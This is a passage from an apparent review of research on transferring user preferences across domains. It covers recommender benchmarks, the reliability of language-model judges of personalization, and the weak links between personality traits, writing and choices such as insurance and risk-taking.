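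PerRecBench has 600 groups of two, three or four people. It is scored with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Perfect order gives 1, reversed order gives −1, and guessing averages 0. Tan and colleagues tested 19 language models, whose average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.18, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the highest. A score of 0.18 corresponds to putting about 59% of pairs in the right order if there are no ties. All 19 models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. A more lasting finding is that PerRecBench scores correlated only weakly with MAE. One published method had a moderate MAE but ordered people worse than guessing would.

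Subtracting the average does not completely remove rating habits, because nobody can give more than five stars. Omar's relative rating cannot exceed +0.2, while Ruth's can reach +2.4. Whenever two people give a product the same number of stars, the harsher rater comes first. The prompts include each person's average rating, so a model could exploit this without using any information about taste. A baseline that always put the harsher rater first would show how much this affects the results, but Tan and colleagues do not report one.

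PerRecBench also does not test transfer, because the history it supplies can contain very similar products. In one example, a shopper whose average rating is 3.9 gave a pod coffee machine five stars. The most similar item in the shopper's history is a coffee percolator, which the shopper gave two stars. All five models shown guessed between two and four stars for the pod machine, perhaps because they treated a complaint about one percolator as a dislike of coffee makers.

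Combining the two designs would settle the question for MemoryCD. Models would take groups of shoppers who bought the same kitchen product and order them by relative rating, using only their electronics reviews as history. If the models still did better than guessing, and a stranger's reviews helped less, something more specific than rating habits would have transferred.

### Mapping tastes from one domain to another

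Research on this problem is much older than chatbots. Recommender systems commonly describe each person and each product by a vector, chosen so that the product of the two vectors approximates the person's rating. A person who uses a bookshop and a film site has one vector for each. EMCDR, a method from 2017, learned a function that turns the first into the second. It can be written as finding the function f that minimizes

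Σ ‖f(book vector of person u) − film vector of person u‖²

over the people who use both sites. For someone new to the film site, the system applies f to their book vector and recommends films that match the result. The method doesn't need books and films to share any attributes. It is enough that people with certain tastes in books tend to have certain tastes in films, even if nobody knows why.

*A Survey on Cross-domain Recommendation* (2021) describes two alternatives. The simplest gives each person a single vector for both domains, which assumes that their preferences are the same everywhere. Another adds a shared part to a part specific to each domain:

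book vector = shared part + book part

film vector = shared part + film part

Only the preferences shared by both product categories carry over. This matches the distinction between general and topic-bound tastes, but the system has to learn from purchases which tastes are general.

### Transferring only some preferences

In *Multi-TAP*, Kang and Lee (2026) question whether a person has one set of tastes even within a domain. They divided the products in each Amazon category into three equal groups by price and labeled each shopper's spending in that category as low, medium or high. They then checked how many shoppers kept the same label from one category to another.

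Shoppers' price preferences often carried over weakly from one product category to another. Between some pairs of electronics categories, such as car electronics and GPS devices, only about 31% of the shoppers who bought expensive items in one also did so in the other. The figure would be 33% if the three price labels were equally common and unrelated between categories. Shoppers who bought cheap items were often even less consistent. Preferences for popular products also carried over weakly.

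This suggests that it would be hard to predict which laptop Ruth will buy from the price of her headphones, and harder still from her emails. But the figures probably make people look more changeable than they are. In the main recommendation data, shoppers averaged about 25 electronics purchases, spread over many categories. A label based on one or two purchases can change even if the person's attitude to money does not. People may also spend heavily on one thing because they economize on another, a stable preference that the price labels would miss.

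Kang and Lee's system, Multi-TAP, therefore tries to transfer preferences selectively. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes five short descriptions of the shopper in each domain. They cover price, product ratings, popularity, the variety of categories the shopper buys from, and how often they buy from each.
2. The system converts the descriptions into vectors and combines them into one vector per domain.
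3. It makes a copy of the target vector and uses it to draw in matching information from the source vector.
4. During training, it pulls the target vector towards this enriched copy while also learning to predict purchases in the target domain.

Kang and Lee trained on purchases made before 2019 and tested on later ones. They measured the hit ratio, the share of shoppers for whom a real later purchase appeared among five recommendations. All the hit ratios are low because the system chose from tens of thousands of products. In 19 of 20 transfers between pairs of domains, Multi-TAP did better than three methods that use only target-domain purchases. In the remaining transfer, from clothing to sports goods, the target-only method LightGCN scored 2.20% and Multi-TAP scored 2.08%.

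Multi-TAP's advantage in transferring preferences from home goods to electronics depends on the baseline. Its hit ratio was 2.44%, which Kang and Lee describe as a 36.3% improvement over the best competing cross-domain method. But LightGCN reached 2.21% without any home-goods data. All five competing cross-domain methods scored lower than LightGCN, so the extra history hurt their performance. Multi-TAP beat LightGCN by 0.23 percentage points, less than the 0.38-point spread between Multi-TAP's repeated runs.

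The lead was much larger in other pairs. From electronics to home goods, for example, Multi-TAP scored 3.23% and LightGCN 1.77%. Some of that lead may not come from transfer, because Multi-TAP also has written descriptions of how the person shops in the target domain. Everyone in the test had some history in the target domain, so the experiment shows what a second domain can add to existing knowledge of a shopper. It does not show how accurate cross-domain predictions would be for someone with no such history.

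### Predicting tastes from the accounts a person follows

The accounts people follow on social media cover many fields. *Item Silk Road* (2017) found that people's social connections helped predict their travel preferences. Lotan, Solomon and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to 14 fields, including musicians, politicians, food chains and car makers, in *Social Knowledge for Cross-Domain User Preference Modeling*.

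Lotan and colleagues started from vectors for about 200,000 popular Twitter accounts. An earlier project had learned these vectors from who follows whom, so accounts with many followers in common have similar vectors. They represented each of roughly 12,000 users by the average of the vectors of the accounts the user follows. To predict a user's taste in music, they removed the 20 candidate musicians from this average and then ranked the candidates by how similar their vectors were to the user's.

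The baseline ranked the candidates by follower count, which makes it a population baseline. Scores are mean average precision, which reaches 1 when every candidate the user follows ranks above every candidate the user does not follow.

| Field | Popularity baseline | All other accounts the user follows | Only accounts from the 13 other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV shows | 0.365 | 0.635 | 0.551 |
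| TV stations | 0.469 | 0.618 | 0.603 |
| Musicians | 0.520 | 0.633 | 0.591 |
| Sports teams | 0.349 | 0.510 | 0.385 |
| Fashion | 0.372 | 0.447 | 0.373 |
| Food chains | 0.492 | 0.499 | 0.481 |
| Car makers | 0.472 | 0.437 | 0.434 |
| Average of all 14 fields | 0.468 | 0.571 | 0.522 |

Only the last column is a strict cross-domain test, because in the middle column a user's profile can still include hundreds of musicians outside the 20 candidates. Restricting the profile to the listed accounts in other fields roughly halved the average gain over popularity, from 0.103 to 0.054.

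Lotan and colleagues attribute some of the loss to the smaller profiles, which shrank from 1,972 accounts to about 40. But their results suggest that size was not the main reason, because ten accounts drawn at random from everything a user follows gave 0.532, more than the 40 from other fields. The lack of accounts from the target field is a more likely cause, though the listed accounts are also so popular that following them may reveal little about a user.

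Some of the remaining gain comes from fields that overlap heavily. The comedians include Jimmy Fallon and Trevor Noah, and the TV shows include *The Tonight Show* and *The Daily Show*, which they hosted. CNN Breaking News is listed as a news outlet and CNN as a TV station. Predicting one from the other requires little knowledge of a person's general tastes. The result for musicians is more impressive because that list overlaps less with the others. For fashion, food chains and car makers, which are the closest to shopping, using accounts from other fields gave no real improvement over predicting from popularity.

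GPT-4o produced a similar pattern without the Twitter vectors. When it was given the names of 12 accounts from other fields, its average score rose from 0.490 to 0.553. The score rose from 0.492 to 0.496 for food chains and from 0.472 to 0.480 for car makers.

Lotan and colleagues think demographics account for much of the link between preferences in different fields. Classifiers can estimate age, gender, ethnicity, education and politics from the same user vectors, and these estimates differ between the followers of different accounts. Almost 90% of the followers of Chuck Schumer, Bernie Sanders and Nancy Pelosi were classified as Democrats. A system that infers someone's politics from the comedians they follow can make a good guess at their news channel, but it would make the same guess for anyone of the same age and politics. To show how much of the gain comes from individual preferences,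 Lotan and colleagues would need a separate population baseline for each demographic group.

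## Learning from a researcher's papers and writing reports for them

A shopper's later rating shows whether a prediction was right. There is no such record when a system writes a long text for one person, so researchers need another way to judge whether the text suits that person, and many use a language model. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) evaluated one system with both a model judge and the people it was writing for in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*.

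The MyScholarQA system infers a researcher's interests from scientific papers (the source setting) and uses them to tailor literature reports for that researcher to read (the target setting). These settings differ more than two emails do, since someone who writes formal proofs may still want a new field explained through examples.

### From papers to profile to report

MyScholarQA works in four steps:

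1. The user picks papers. In the main study each participant chose five, which they might have written, wished they had written, found inspiring or needed for a current project. The profile therefore reflects what people like to read as well as how they write.
2. A language model writes a profile of one-sentence inferences about the user, each with links to the passages behind it. The user can edit an inference or switch it off.
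3. When the user asks a question, a model proposes actions for the report, such as adding a section on metrics or skipping basic definitions. It bases some actions on the profile and the question, and others on the question alone. The user chooses which to keep.
4. The system searches for papers, groups them into sections and writes the report. It highlights the passages where it carried out each action.

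The profile has five categories: knowledge, research style (how the person likes to do research), writing style (tone, argument and ways of explaining), audience (whom the person writes for) and positions (what the person believes or argues). The list of actions helps in studying transfer because it separates cases where the profile is wrong about the person from cases where it is right but irrelevant to the question.

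### The automatic scores

For the automatic evaluation, Balepur and colleagues paired existing research questions with sets of computer science papers that shared a first author. Each of the 291 test pairs stood in for a user, although the first author had not asked the question. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In profiles written by the model the system uses, 97.1% of inferences were consistent with the papers they cited. Given a profile and two lists of actions, the judge chose the personalized list over the generic one in 91% to 95% of cases, depending on which model had written the lists. The finished reports scored higher than those of five other systems on three of five measures.

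Personalized actions were less often free of conflict with the user's question (72% to 84%) than generic ones (89% to 94%). With the model DeepSeek-V3, the personalized figure was 76.5% when the author's papers were close to the question and 69% when they were far from it, so the profile was a worse guide for more distant questions.

One of the researchers rated a sample of the action comparisons without seeing the judge's answers and agreed with the judge 93.3% of the time. But the judge was asked which list better matched the profile, and a model had written one of the lists from that same profile. A high win rate was therefore almost guaranteed, whether or not the user would have wanted any of the actions.

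### What the researchers said

In a preliminary study, however, five students liked about 60% of the personalized actions and about 60% of the generic ones. All five did prefer their personalized report to a generic one from the system that MyScholarQA builds on.

The main study consisted of 90-minute interviews with 21 computer science researchers who already used such tools. Each brought three questions of their own. They spent about 45 minutes correcting their profile, then chose actions and rated how well each action was carried out in the report. They were satisfied with 73% of what they reviewed, across 1,044 judgments.

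One of the researchers sorted the complaints into 20 types. These were the nine most common:

| Output | Complaint | Share of complaints about that output |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Uses terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | Applies something true of a few papers to the user in general | 17.9% |
| Profile | Presents a convention of the field as a personal trait | 12.8% |
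| Profile | Draws a false contrast ("You are X, not Y") | 12.2% |
| Action | Is so specific that it would narrow the report too much | 43.8% |
| Action | Drifts away from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Is too vague to be informative | 38.0% |
| Report | Presents the content in the wrong style or format | 25.3% |
| Report | Ignores part of what the action required | 22.8% |

Several of the profile errors come from generalizing incorrectly from the source. One is treating a convention of the field as a personal trait. The same confusion of the group with the individual could easily happen with the Enron emails.

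Balepur and colleagues somewhat overstate the case when they write that their automatic measures missed every one of these problems, because those measures already scored how specific each inference was and whether the report followed each action. But the measures could not detect some rarer complaints. Participants rejected inferences that were true of their papers but concerned work they didn't care about, and they turned down actions because they doubted the system could carry them out. Checking the profile against the papers cannot reveal either objection.

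The researchers then tested whether model judges could have predicted the complaints. They matched each output a participant disliked with two the same participant liked, so always answering "satisfied" would be right two times in three. Four models received the information the participant had seen, a definition of the problem and six worked examples. None did significantly better than always answering "satisfied". However, some problems had only about 50 test cases, and with 50 cases even 76% accuracy would not be significantly better. The experiment therefore shows that none of the four models was a very good judge, but it could have missed a modest ability to predict complaints.

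The interviews have other gaps as a test of transfer. Participants had corrected their profiles and picked their actions before they saw a report, so their satisfaction partly reflects their own corrections. Nobody received a report based on a stranger's profile, though a computer scientist might have been pleased with one of those too. Only five students compared personalized reports with generic ones.

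### Where personalization fails, stage by stage

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, looked for the same gap between models and people in ordinary chatbot use. They took 550 conversations by 50 users, mostly from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and divided personalization into three stages. Three paid annotators, rather than the users themselves, judged the results at each stage.

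**Extracting attributes.** Llama 3.3 70B extracted lasting facts and preferences from each user's conversations, such as "user prefers bullet points". Annotators made 5,949 judgments on 1,983 of these attributes, some of which came from synthetic conversations for comparison. They found problems with an additional 22% of attributes when the conversations were real. Of the doubtful attributes, 53.9% were overgeneralizations, such as concluding from a single translation request that someone is learning French. Another 16.1% mistook details of the task for facts about the user, such as five years of marketing experience that came from a fictional cover letter.

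The annotators also often disagreed with each other. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.314, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The first fix was a small classifier, trained on the annotators' judgments, that flags unsupported attributes. It caught 92.6% of the problematic ones, and 59.1% of those it flagged were problematic. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.726, compared with 0.634 for the best general model. In a trial with 250 attributes, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90% when the extracting model revised or removed the flagged ones. Part of this rise may come from vaguer wording, since "has asked about French" is harder to reject than "is learning French" but also less useful.

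**Selecting what is relevant.** The annotators then saw users' attributes next to 41 new requests and decided whether each attribute should affect the answer. This stage is the closest to transfer, because the requests came from a separate dataset and were unrelated to the conversations. Across 11,919 judgments, people marked about 20% of attributes as relevant, while five language models marked 40% to 60%. Average kappa was 0.426 between people, 0.597 between models, and 0.300 between models and people. Agreement among several models is therefore poor evidence that their judgments match people's.

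The second fix was to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, by rewarding it when its decision matched the annotators' majority. Before training, the model had marked "the user is creative" as relevant to a factual question about musical modes and scales. Training raised its F1 score from 0.417 to 0.641, above the 0.515 of the best untrained model. It became more selective, so it missed more attributes that people thought relevant. Zhang and colleagues have not shown that either fix works for other groups of users.

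**Writing the response.** In the last stage, five models answered each request with and without attributes selected by people, which kept errors in the earlier stages from affecting the result. Annotators compared the two answers on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference and higher scores favored the personalized answer. In 54.6% of cases, they rated the personalized answer no better than the generic one. Their average over 1,101 ratings was 3.18, a very slight preference for personalization. The same five models also judged the answers, and all gave higher ratings than the annotators did.

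| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with people's average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

Llama inflated its ratings the most, but they still correlated most strongly with people's. This inflation matters most when a study claims that personalized answers beat generic ones. It matters less when a study ranks several personalized systems, if the judge inflates all their ratings equally.

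People's ratings correlated with each other at only 0.325, so the judges' correlations are less poor than they look. Averaging three ratings reduces noise, so if a fourth person agreed with the three annotators as well as they agreed with each other, that person's ratings should correlate with the average at about 0.325 × √(3 / (1 + 2 × 0.325)), or 0.44. The best judges' correlations are somewhat below this, and those of Gemma and Qwen are far below it. Models that Zhang and colleagues trained specifically to predict the ratings reached only about 0.3.

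### Why model judges reward visible personalization

A judge given a profile and a response has to look for evidence that they match. It can easily find an opening such as "Given your interest in machine learning", but to notice that the response left out a definition the user already knows, it would have to work out what a generic answer would have contained.

Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, though not for every model. Several of the open-weight judges gave higher ratings to responses that mentioned an attribute outright, while for people the difference was only 0.03 points. GPT-5.4 was close to people, but Claude also departed from human judgment, rating such responses 0.39 points lower. Across the five models, those that mentioned attributes most often in their own responses also rewarded mentions most as judges, with a correlation of 0.90. Using one model as both writer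 and judge could therefore hide its tendency to mention attributes too often.

Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran a more direct test in *APM*. They told a model to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about any user. A second model then rated how personalized the responses were, nominally from 1 to 10.

| What the judge knew about the user | Ordinary response | Response told to sound personal |
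|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.90 | 8.89 |
| A random list of attributes | 4.87 | 5.48 |
| A made-up persona | 0.81 | 1.78 |

Giving the judge a profile removed most, but not all, of the effect. The judge's rating of general quality fell from 8.06 to 6.46, so the higher scores did not come from better writing. General quality can also distort the scores. When the judge had the list of attributes, ordinary responses from a much smaller model scored 3.41, compared with 4.87 for the larger model, although neither model knew anything about the user.

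Spohn and colleagues propose a way to cancel such biases. The judge gives a score s for each of ten narrow features of style, such as how persuasive a response is. For a random half of the scores, the researchers use 11 − s instead, as if the user disliked that feature. A response written without knowledge of the user then has an expected score of

½ · s + ½ · (11 − s) = 5.5

whatever the judge's bias. The responses that only pretended to be personal scored 5.42 on this measure.

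Their benchmark uses the same idea for simulated users. A hidden random rule links how a user writes to what they want to read, so enthusiastic writers might prefer persuasive answers in one run and dislike them in the next. A system can score well only by learning the rule. This tests learning fairly, but because the rule is random, the benchmark cannot show whether real people's writing is linked to what they like to read.

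### What a judge's score says about transfer

In a transfer test scored by a model, the writer and the judge often receive the same profile. If the profile is wrong for the target setting, both make the same mistake. Suppose an assistant explains Ruth's diagnosis briefly because her emails are short. A judge whose profile of her says she "prefers short answers" will give the explanation a high score, even if she wanted a longer one. The score shows that the assistant applied the preference, but a transfer test is meant to find out whether Ruth has that preference when she reads about her health.

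A wrong-person control solves only part of this problem, because it can show that the system used something specific to Ruth but not that she wanted it used.

Only Ruth can settle that, and few studies ask the user. Balepur and colleagues surveyed 31 papers on personalization from a major 2025 conference on language processing. More than half used models as judges, ten checked whether their judge was reliable, and two ran studies with the people the system was personalizing for.

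An alternative is to compare the output with something the person wrote. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Deep Research*, built a system much like MyScholarQA and had a model judge its reports against authentic abstracts, posts, reports and speeches by the same people. This ties the score to a real person's behavior, but it gives higher scores to reports that resemble the person's own writing, and a researcher may want a report because it contains what they would not have written themselves.

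### The case for automatic judges

The best defence of using models to judge on someone's behalf is that other people are not much better at it. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave GPT-4 and human annotators descriptions of survey respondents and asked them to predict 300 of the respondents' answers. GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the majority vote of three annotators. On the 48 answers where GPT-4's output expressed confidence, it was right 79.2% of the time.

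*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small sample of comparisons between models' answers. On ordinary prompts, people agreed with model judges 89.5% of the time. On prompts tailored to a particular user, this fell to 50%, but agreement between people fell further, to 40%. By the same reasoning, Zhang and colleagues' finding that models disagree with three strangers doesn't show that models disagree with the users.

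Model judges also do well when they are told exactly what to look for. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a judge that received the user's true intent and a list of error types agreed closely with two human annotators, with a weighted kappa of 0.87. Judges without such guidance do worse. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of answers, one written to meet a list of what the user wanted and the other not to. Human annotators who had the list easily told the two apart, giving average scores of at least 4.84 out of 5 to the first kind and at most 1.49 to the second. Models that saw neither the list nor a profile picked the right answer at most 75.9% of the time. The comparisons in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) were less contrived, and there a judge agreed in 90.1% of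 cases with the majority of graduate students, who were again working from someone else's profile.

Interviews also take a lot of time. A team comparing twenty versions of a system cannot interview 21 researchers for 90 minutes about each one. Balepur and colleagues themselves recommend automatic measures for routine checks, such as whether citations are accurate.

This defence works for checking whether a response follows a preference the user has confirmed for the current task. It does not help much with transfer, where nobody has yet confirmed that the preference applies. The MyScholarQA interviews are better evidence on that question because they compared judges with the users' own reactions, and the judges had no clear success.

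Researchers can test a model judge before using it. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces one human rating of each item with the model's rating and checks whether agreement within the panel drops by more than a small margin. About 100 items are often enough. Across 201 combinations of model and dataset, models passed in 35.3% of cases, or 47.3% when each used its best prompt. The main test measures only the judgment that raters share, so a pass would justify replacing strangers' ratings of a personalized report with a model's, but not the rating of the person who asked for the report.

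## Personality as the link between writing and choice

Ruth's work emails don't mention laptops or holidays, so they can help an assistant predict what she will buy only if something about her affects both her writing and her purchases. Personality is an obvious candidate. The hypothesis is that writing reveals stable traits, such as how sociable or anxious someone is, and that these traits shape the person's choices in every domain. If so, an assistant could infer Ruth's traits from her emails and use them to predict her choice of laptop, holiday or anything else.

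Most research on this idea uses the Big Five, a standard set of broad traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). The hypothesis requires that people's writing be linked to their traits, and their traits to their choices. Psychologists usually measure each link with a correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 or −1 when one predicts the other perfectly.

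### From text to trait

In *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*, Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014) predicted Facebook users' Big Five traits from their status updates. Each user had completed a personality questionnaire and written at least 1,000 words. Ruth would reach that total with 50 emails of 20 words each.

The method counted each user's words and short phrases, and how often the user wrote about each of 2,000 topics. A statistical model then learned from 66,732 users how to weight these counts to predict each trait. For 4,824 other users, the predictions correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.42 for extraversion, 0.37 for conscientiousness, and 0.35 for both agreeableness and neuroticism. The average was 0.38, so the text accounted for about 14% (0.38 squared) of the variation in the questionnaire scores.

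For 745 of these users, a friend had also rated their personality. The friends' ratings correlated with the users' own at 0.32, compared with 0.39 for the text scores. But the friends had answered only two questions per trait, and ratings by people who know someone well usually correlate with that person's own at between 0.4 and 0.6. The text scores were also fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.70 between one six-month period and the next.

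Work emails might reveal less about personality than status updates do. A status update goes to all of a user's friends and is often about the user, while Ruth's emails are mostly about deadlines. Park and colleagues want further validation before anyone applies their model to other kinds of text.

Some of the most informative words also reflect tastes rather than style. Users the model rated as introverted wrote more often about computers and books. If Ruth's emails mentioned computers, an assistant could use that fact directly, without first concluding that she is an introvert.

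Facebook Likes, the pages and posts a user has publicly endorsed, predict traits better than status updates do. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell used data from 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item questionnaire. Predictions from Likes correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.56, and friends' ratings at 0.49. Only spouses came close to the computer, according to Stanford News (2015). But a Like is already a statement of preference, so the study shows that people's tastes reveal their traits. This is useful to a shop that knows what a customer likes, but of little use to someone who has only the customer's emails.

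### From trait to behavior

In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel challenged the idea that traits make people behave consistently. In the studies he reviewed, a person's behavior in one situation was a poor guide to their behavior in another, with correlations rarely above about 0.3. A child who cheats on a test, for example, may be honest about money.

Seymour Epstein, another psychologist, replied in 1979 that most of these studies had looked at single acts. One act is an unreliable measure of a person, just as one question is an unreliable exam. Averaging many acts cancels out much of the influence of mood and circumstance, so averages are far more consistent.

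The effect of averaging is easy to calculate. Suppose that any two of a person's acts correlate at r. The average of n acts then correlates with the average of n others at

n · r / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

and with one single new act at

r · √(n / (1 + (n − 1) · r))

For r = 0.2 and n = 20, this gives:

| Known about the person | To predict | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One act | One other act | 0.20 |
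| Average of 20 acts | One other act | 0.41 |
| Average of 20 acts | Average of 20 other acts | 0.83 |

Epstein's reply rests on the last row. The middle row usually fits an assistant better, because it may have thousands of Ruth's emails but has to predict one laptop purchase. However many acts it has seen, the correlation between its predictions and a single choice cannot exceed √0.2, or about 0.45.

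Even this is optimistic for transfer between settings, because the formulas assume that Ruth's emails correlate with her purchases as strongly as they do with each other. Suppose instead that her emails correlate with each other at 0.5 and with a purchase at only 0.05. The correlation between an unlimited supply of emails and the purchase would then be 0.05 / √0.5, or about 0.07. With more emails, the assistant could learn very accurately how she writes them, but this would barely help it with her shopping.

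### Multiplying the links

If Ruth's emails tell the assistant about her choice only through a trait, the strength of the whole chain is the product of its links:

r(text, choice) = r(text, trait) × r(trait, choice)

With illustrative values of 0.4 and 0.2, the result is 0.08. The first is close to what Park and colleagues found, and the second is a rough middle figure. In the same study, questionnaire scores for neuroticism correlated with life satisfaction at −0.46, but most traits had much weaker links with most outcomes.

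A correlation of 0.08 is of little practical use. If buyers are evenly split between two laptops, the assistant would guess a buyer's preference correctly about 52.5% of the time instead of 50% (assuming the trait score and the preference both follow a bell curve). Several traits together would do better. For example, five unrelated traits, each with links of 0.4 and 0.2, would give a combined correlation of about 0.18.

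The formula holds only if, among people with the same trait score, differences in their emails don't help the assistant predict their choices. It fails if Ruth's emails mention that her laptop is too heavy, or if they reveal her age, income or profession and these affect what she buys. It also fails if the questionnaire is a noisy measure of the trait, because noise weakens both measured links. If 80% of the variation in questionnaire scores reflects the real trait, correcting for the noise raises the product of the two links from 0.08 to 0.08 / 0.8, or 0.10.

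Park and colleagues report how strongly several outcomes correlated with the questionnaire scores and with the text-based scores, so the assumption can be checked. The products below are calculated from those correlations.

| Trait | Outcome | Text to trait | Trait to outcome | Product | Text score to outcome, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Liberal politics | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
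| Extraversion | Number of Facebook friends | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Neuroticism | Life satisfaction | 0.35 | −0.46 | −0.16 | −0.19 |
| Conscientiousness | Impulsiveness | 0.37 | −0.43 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Agreeableness | Liberal politics | 0.35 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.19 |

The product is about right for life satisfaction and impulsiveness, given samples of 1,082 and 549 users, but much too low for the number of friends. It fails most clearly in the last row, where users who described themselves as agreeable were no more or less liberal than others, but users whose writing the model rated as agreeable were noticeably more conservative. The model must have picked up something in the text that correlates with politics but has little to do with agreeableness, perhaps religion or region.

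Text can therefore predict some outcomes better than the chain suggests, but the extra accuracy does not come from personality as the questionnaire measures it. Some of it probably comes from group membership, as Lotan and colleagues suspected about their Twitter results.

These results also suggest that a system does not need to reduce Ruth's writing to five trait scores. If a model had both the emails and purchases of enough people, it could learn to predict purchases directly from the text, using any information that helps.

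### Are cautious people cautious about everything?

Attitudes to risk are a good test of the link between traits and choices, because researchers have observed the same people's decisions in several settings. *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) studied 12,752 employees of the aluminum company Alcoa. In 2004 the employees chose among new or repriced options for five kinds of insurance: health, prescription drugs, dental care, short-term disability and long-term disability. They also decided how much of their retirement contributions to put into low-risk funds.

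The options in each area ranged from more to less financial risk, so Einav and colleagues could check whether employees who took more risk than their coworkers in one area also did so in the others. The correlation between employees' choices in any two areas averaged 0.19. It was 0.59 for the two kinds of disability insurance and 0.40 for health and drug insurance, but only 0.03 to 0.06 between retirement investments and the insurance choices.

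The researchers also measured how much of the variation in each choice they could explain with different information about the employee.

| Choice to explain | The person's five other choices | The same, without the most similar choice | Age, sex, pay and other demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | 22.7% | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| Drug insurance | 24.3% | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| Dental insurance | 10.2% | 7.7% | 2.5% |
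| Short-term disability | 37.4% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Long-term disability | 36.8% | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| Retirement investment | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4.3% |

Within insurance, a person's other choices were more informative than demographics, even when the most similar choice was excluded, so something individual did carry over. But most of the explanatory power for disability insurance came from the other disability choice. For retirement investments, demographics explained about ten times as much as all five insurance decisions together.

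People's choices can correlate weakly even when their attitudes to risk are consistent. Suppose that, out of 100 employees, only the most cautious buys the expensive health plan and only the boldest turns down dental cover. Each employee could have the same attitude to risk in both areas, yet the two choices would hardly correlate. Even within health insurance, employees' choices before and after Alcoa changed its plans correlated at only 0.20. Compared with that rough upper limit, the correlations between different kinds of insurance are fairly high, but those between insurance and retirement investments are still very low.

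The format of the decisions may account for part of the contrast. Employees made all their insurance choices on the same worksheet in the same month, so someone who ticked the most generous option each time would look consistently cautious. Retirement investments had a different format, and employees could change them at any time. Old decisions don't seem to explain the weak link, since it was no stronger among new employees, who had made all six choices recently.

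Einav and colleagues also used a model in which each person had one level of risk aversion across all six areas, but employees as a group could worry more about some kinds of risk than others. They estimated that this model could explain the choices of about 30% of employees.

A person's choices in different areas can also be related because of shared mistakes. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) found that employees who made puzzling choices about health insurance were more likely to make puzzling choices about retirement saving. Inertia or impatience could explain such choices in one area, but not in both. If the common cause is difficulty with financial decisions, an assistant that learned from Ruth's past choices could treat her mistakes as preferences and repeat them in a new setting.

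### What people say about risk and what they do

Insurance and investment are both financial, but Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) covered a much wider range of risks in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*. They gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk taking during a daylong session. Some were attitude questionnaires, with items such as how likely the person would be to go white-water rafting. Others were tasks, mostly with real money at stake, such as choosing between lotteries. The rest were self-reports of how often people did risky things in daily life, such as smoking, drinking and gambling.

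The average correlations between the measures were low:

| | Attitude questionnaires | Tasks | Reported risky activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude questionnaires | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Tasks | | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Reported risky activities | | | 0.18 |

People who described themselves as risk takers were hardly more likely to take risks in the tasks. Measurement noise explains only a little of this mismatch. When 109 participants returned after six months, their questionnaire scores correlated with their earlier ones at 0.68 on average, and their task scores at 0.46. Correcting for noise of this size raises the correlation between questionnaires and tasks from 0.06 to only about 0.11.

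The tasks may be the weak part of the comparison, since they barely agreed with each other either. Frey and colleagues suggest that each task calls for its own strategies and that people form their preferences partly in response to how a task presents the choice. One task would then fail to predict another even for someone with a settled attitude to risk. But the attitude questionnaires and the reports of risky activities both rely on what people say about themselves, so the questionnaires may agree more with those reports than they would with actual behavior.

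Frey and colleagues did find a general tendency to take risks. A single factor accounted for 61% of the variation that their model explained, and more specific factors, such as health, investment and recreation, accounted for the rest. The general factor was very stable, with a correlation of 0.85 over six months. However, the model explained only 31% of the total variation in the measures, so the general factor explained about 19%, almost none of it in the tasks.

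Together, these results matter for transfer because a trait can be real and stable for years and still predict most individual choices poorly. Averaging did not always help, because pooling the lottery tasks gave a score that was not much more stable than the tasks themselves.

The Big Five were only weakly related to the general tendency to take risks. Open and extraverted people took somewhat more risks, and conscientious and agreeable people took somewhat fewer. An assistant that inferred Ruth's Big Five traits from her emails, and then her attitude to risk from those traits, would be relying on another weak relationship before it could predict her choices.

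### PACIFIC and the accuracy of trait-matched preferences

*PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can use personality to connect preferences from unrelated domains, and reports much stronger results. Its example is a friend who likes new experiences, finds parties draining and avoids small talk. A system that searches for similar topics might find the friend's mention of a rooftop party and suggest going to it on Saturday. Someone who understood the friend's personality would suggest trying something new alone or with a few close friends.

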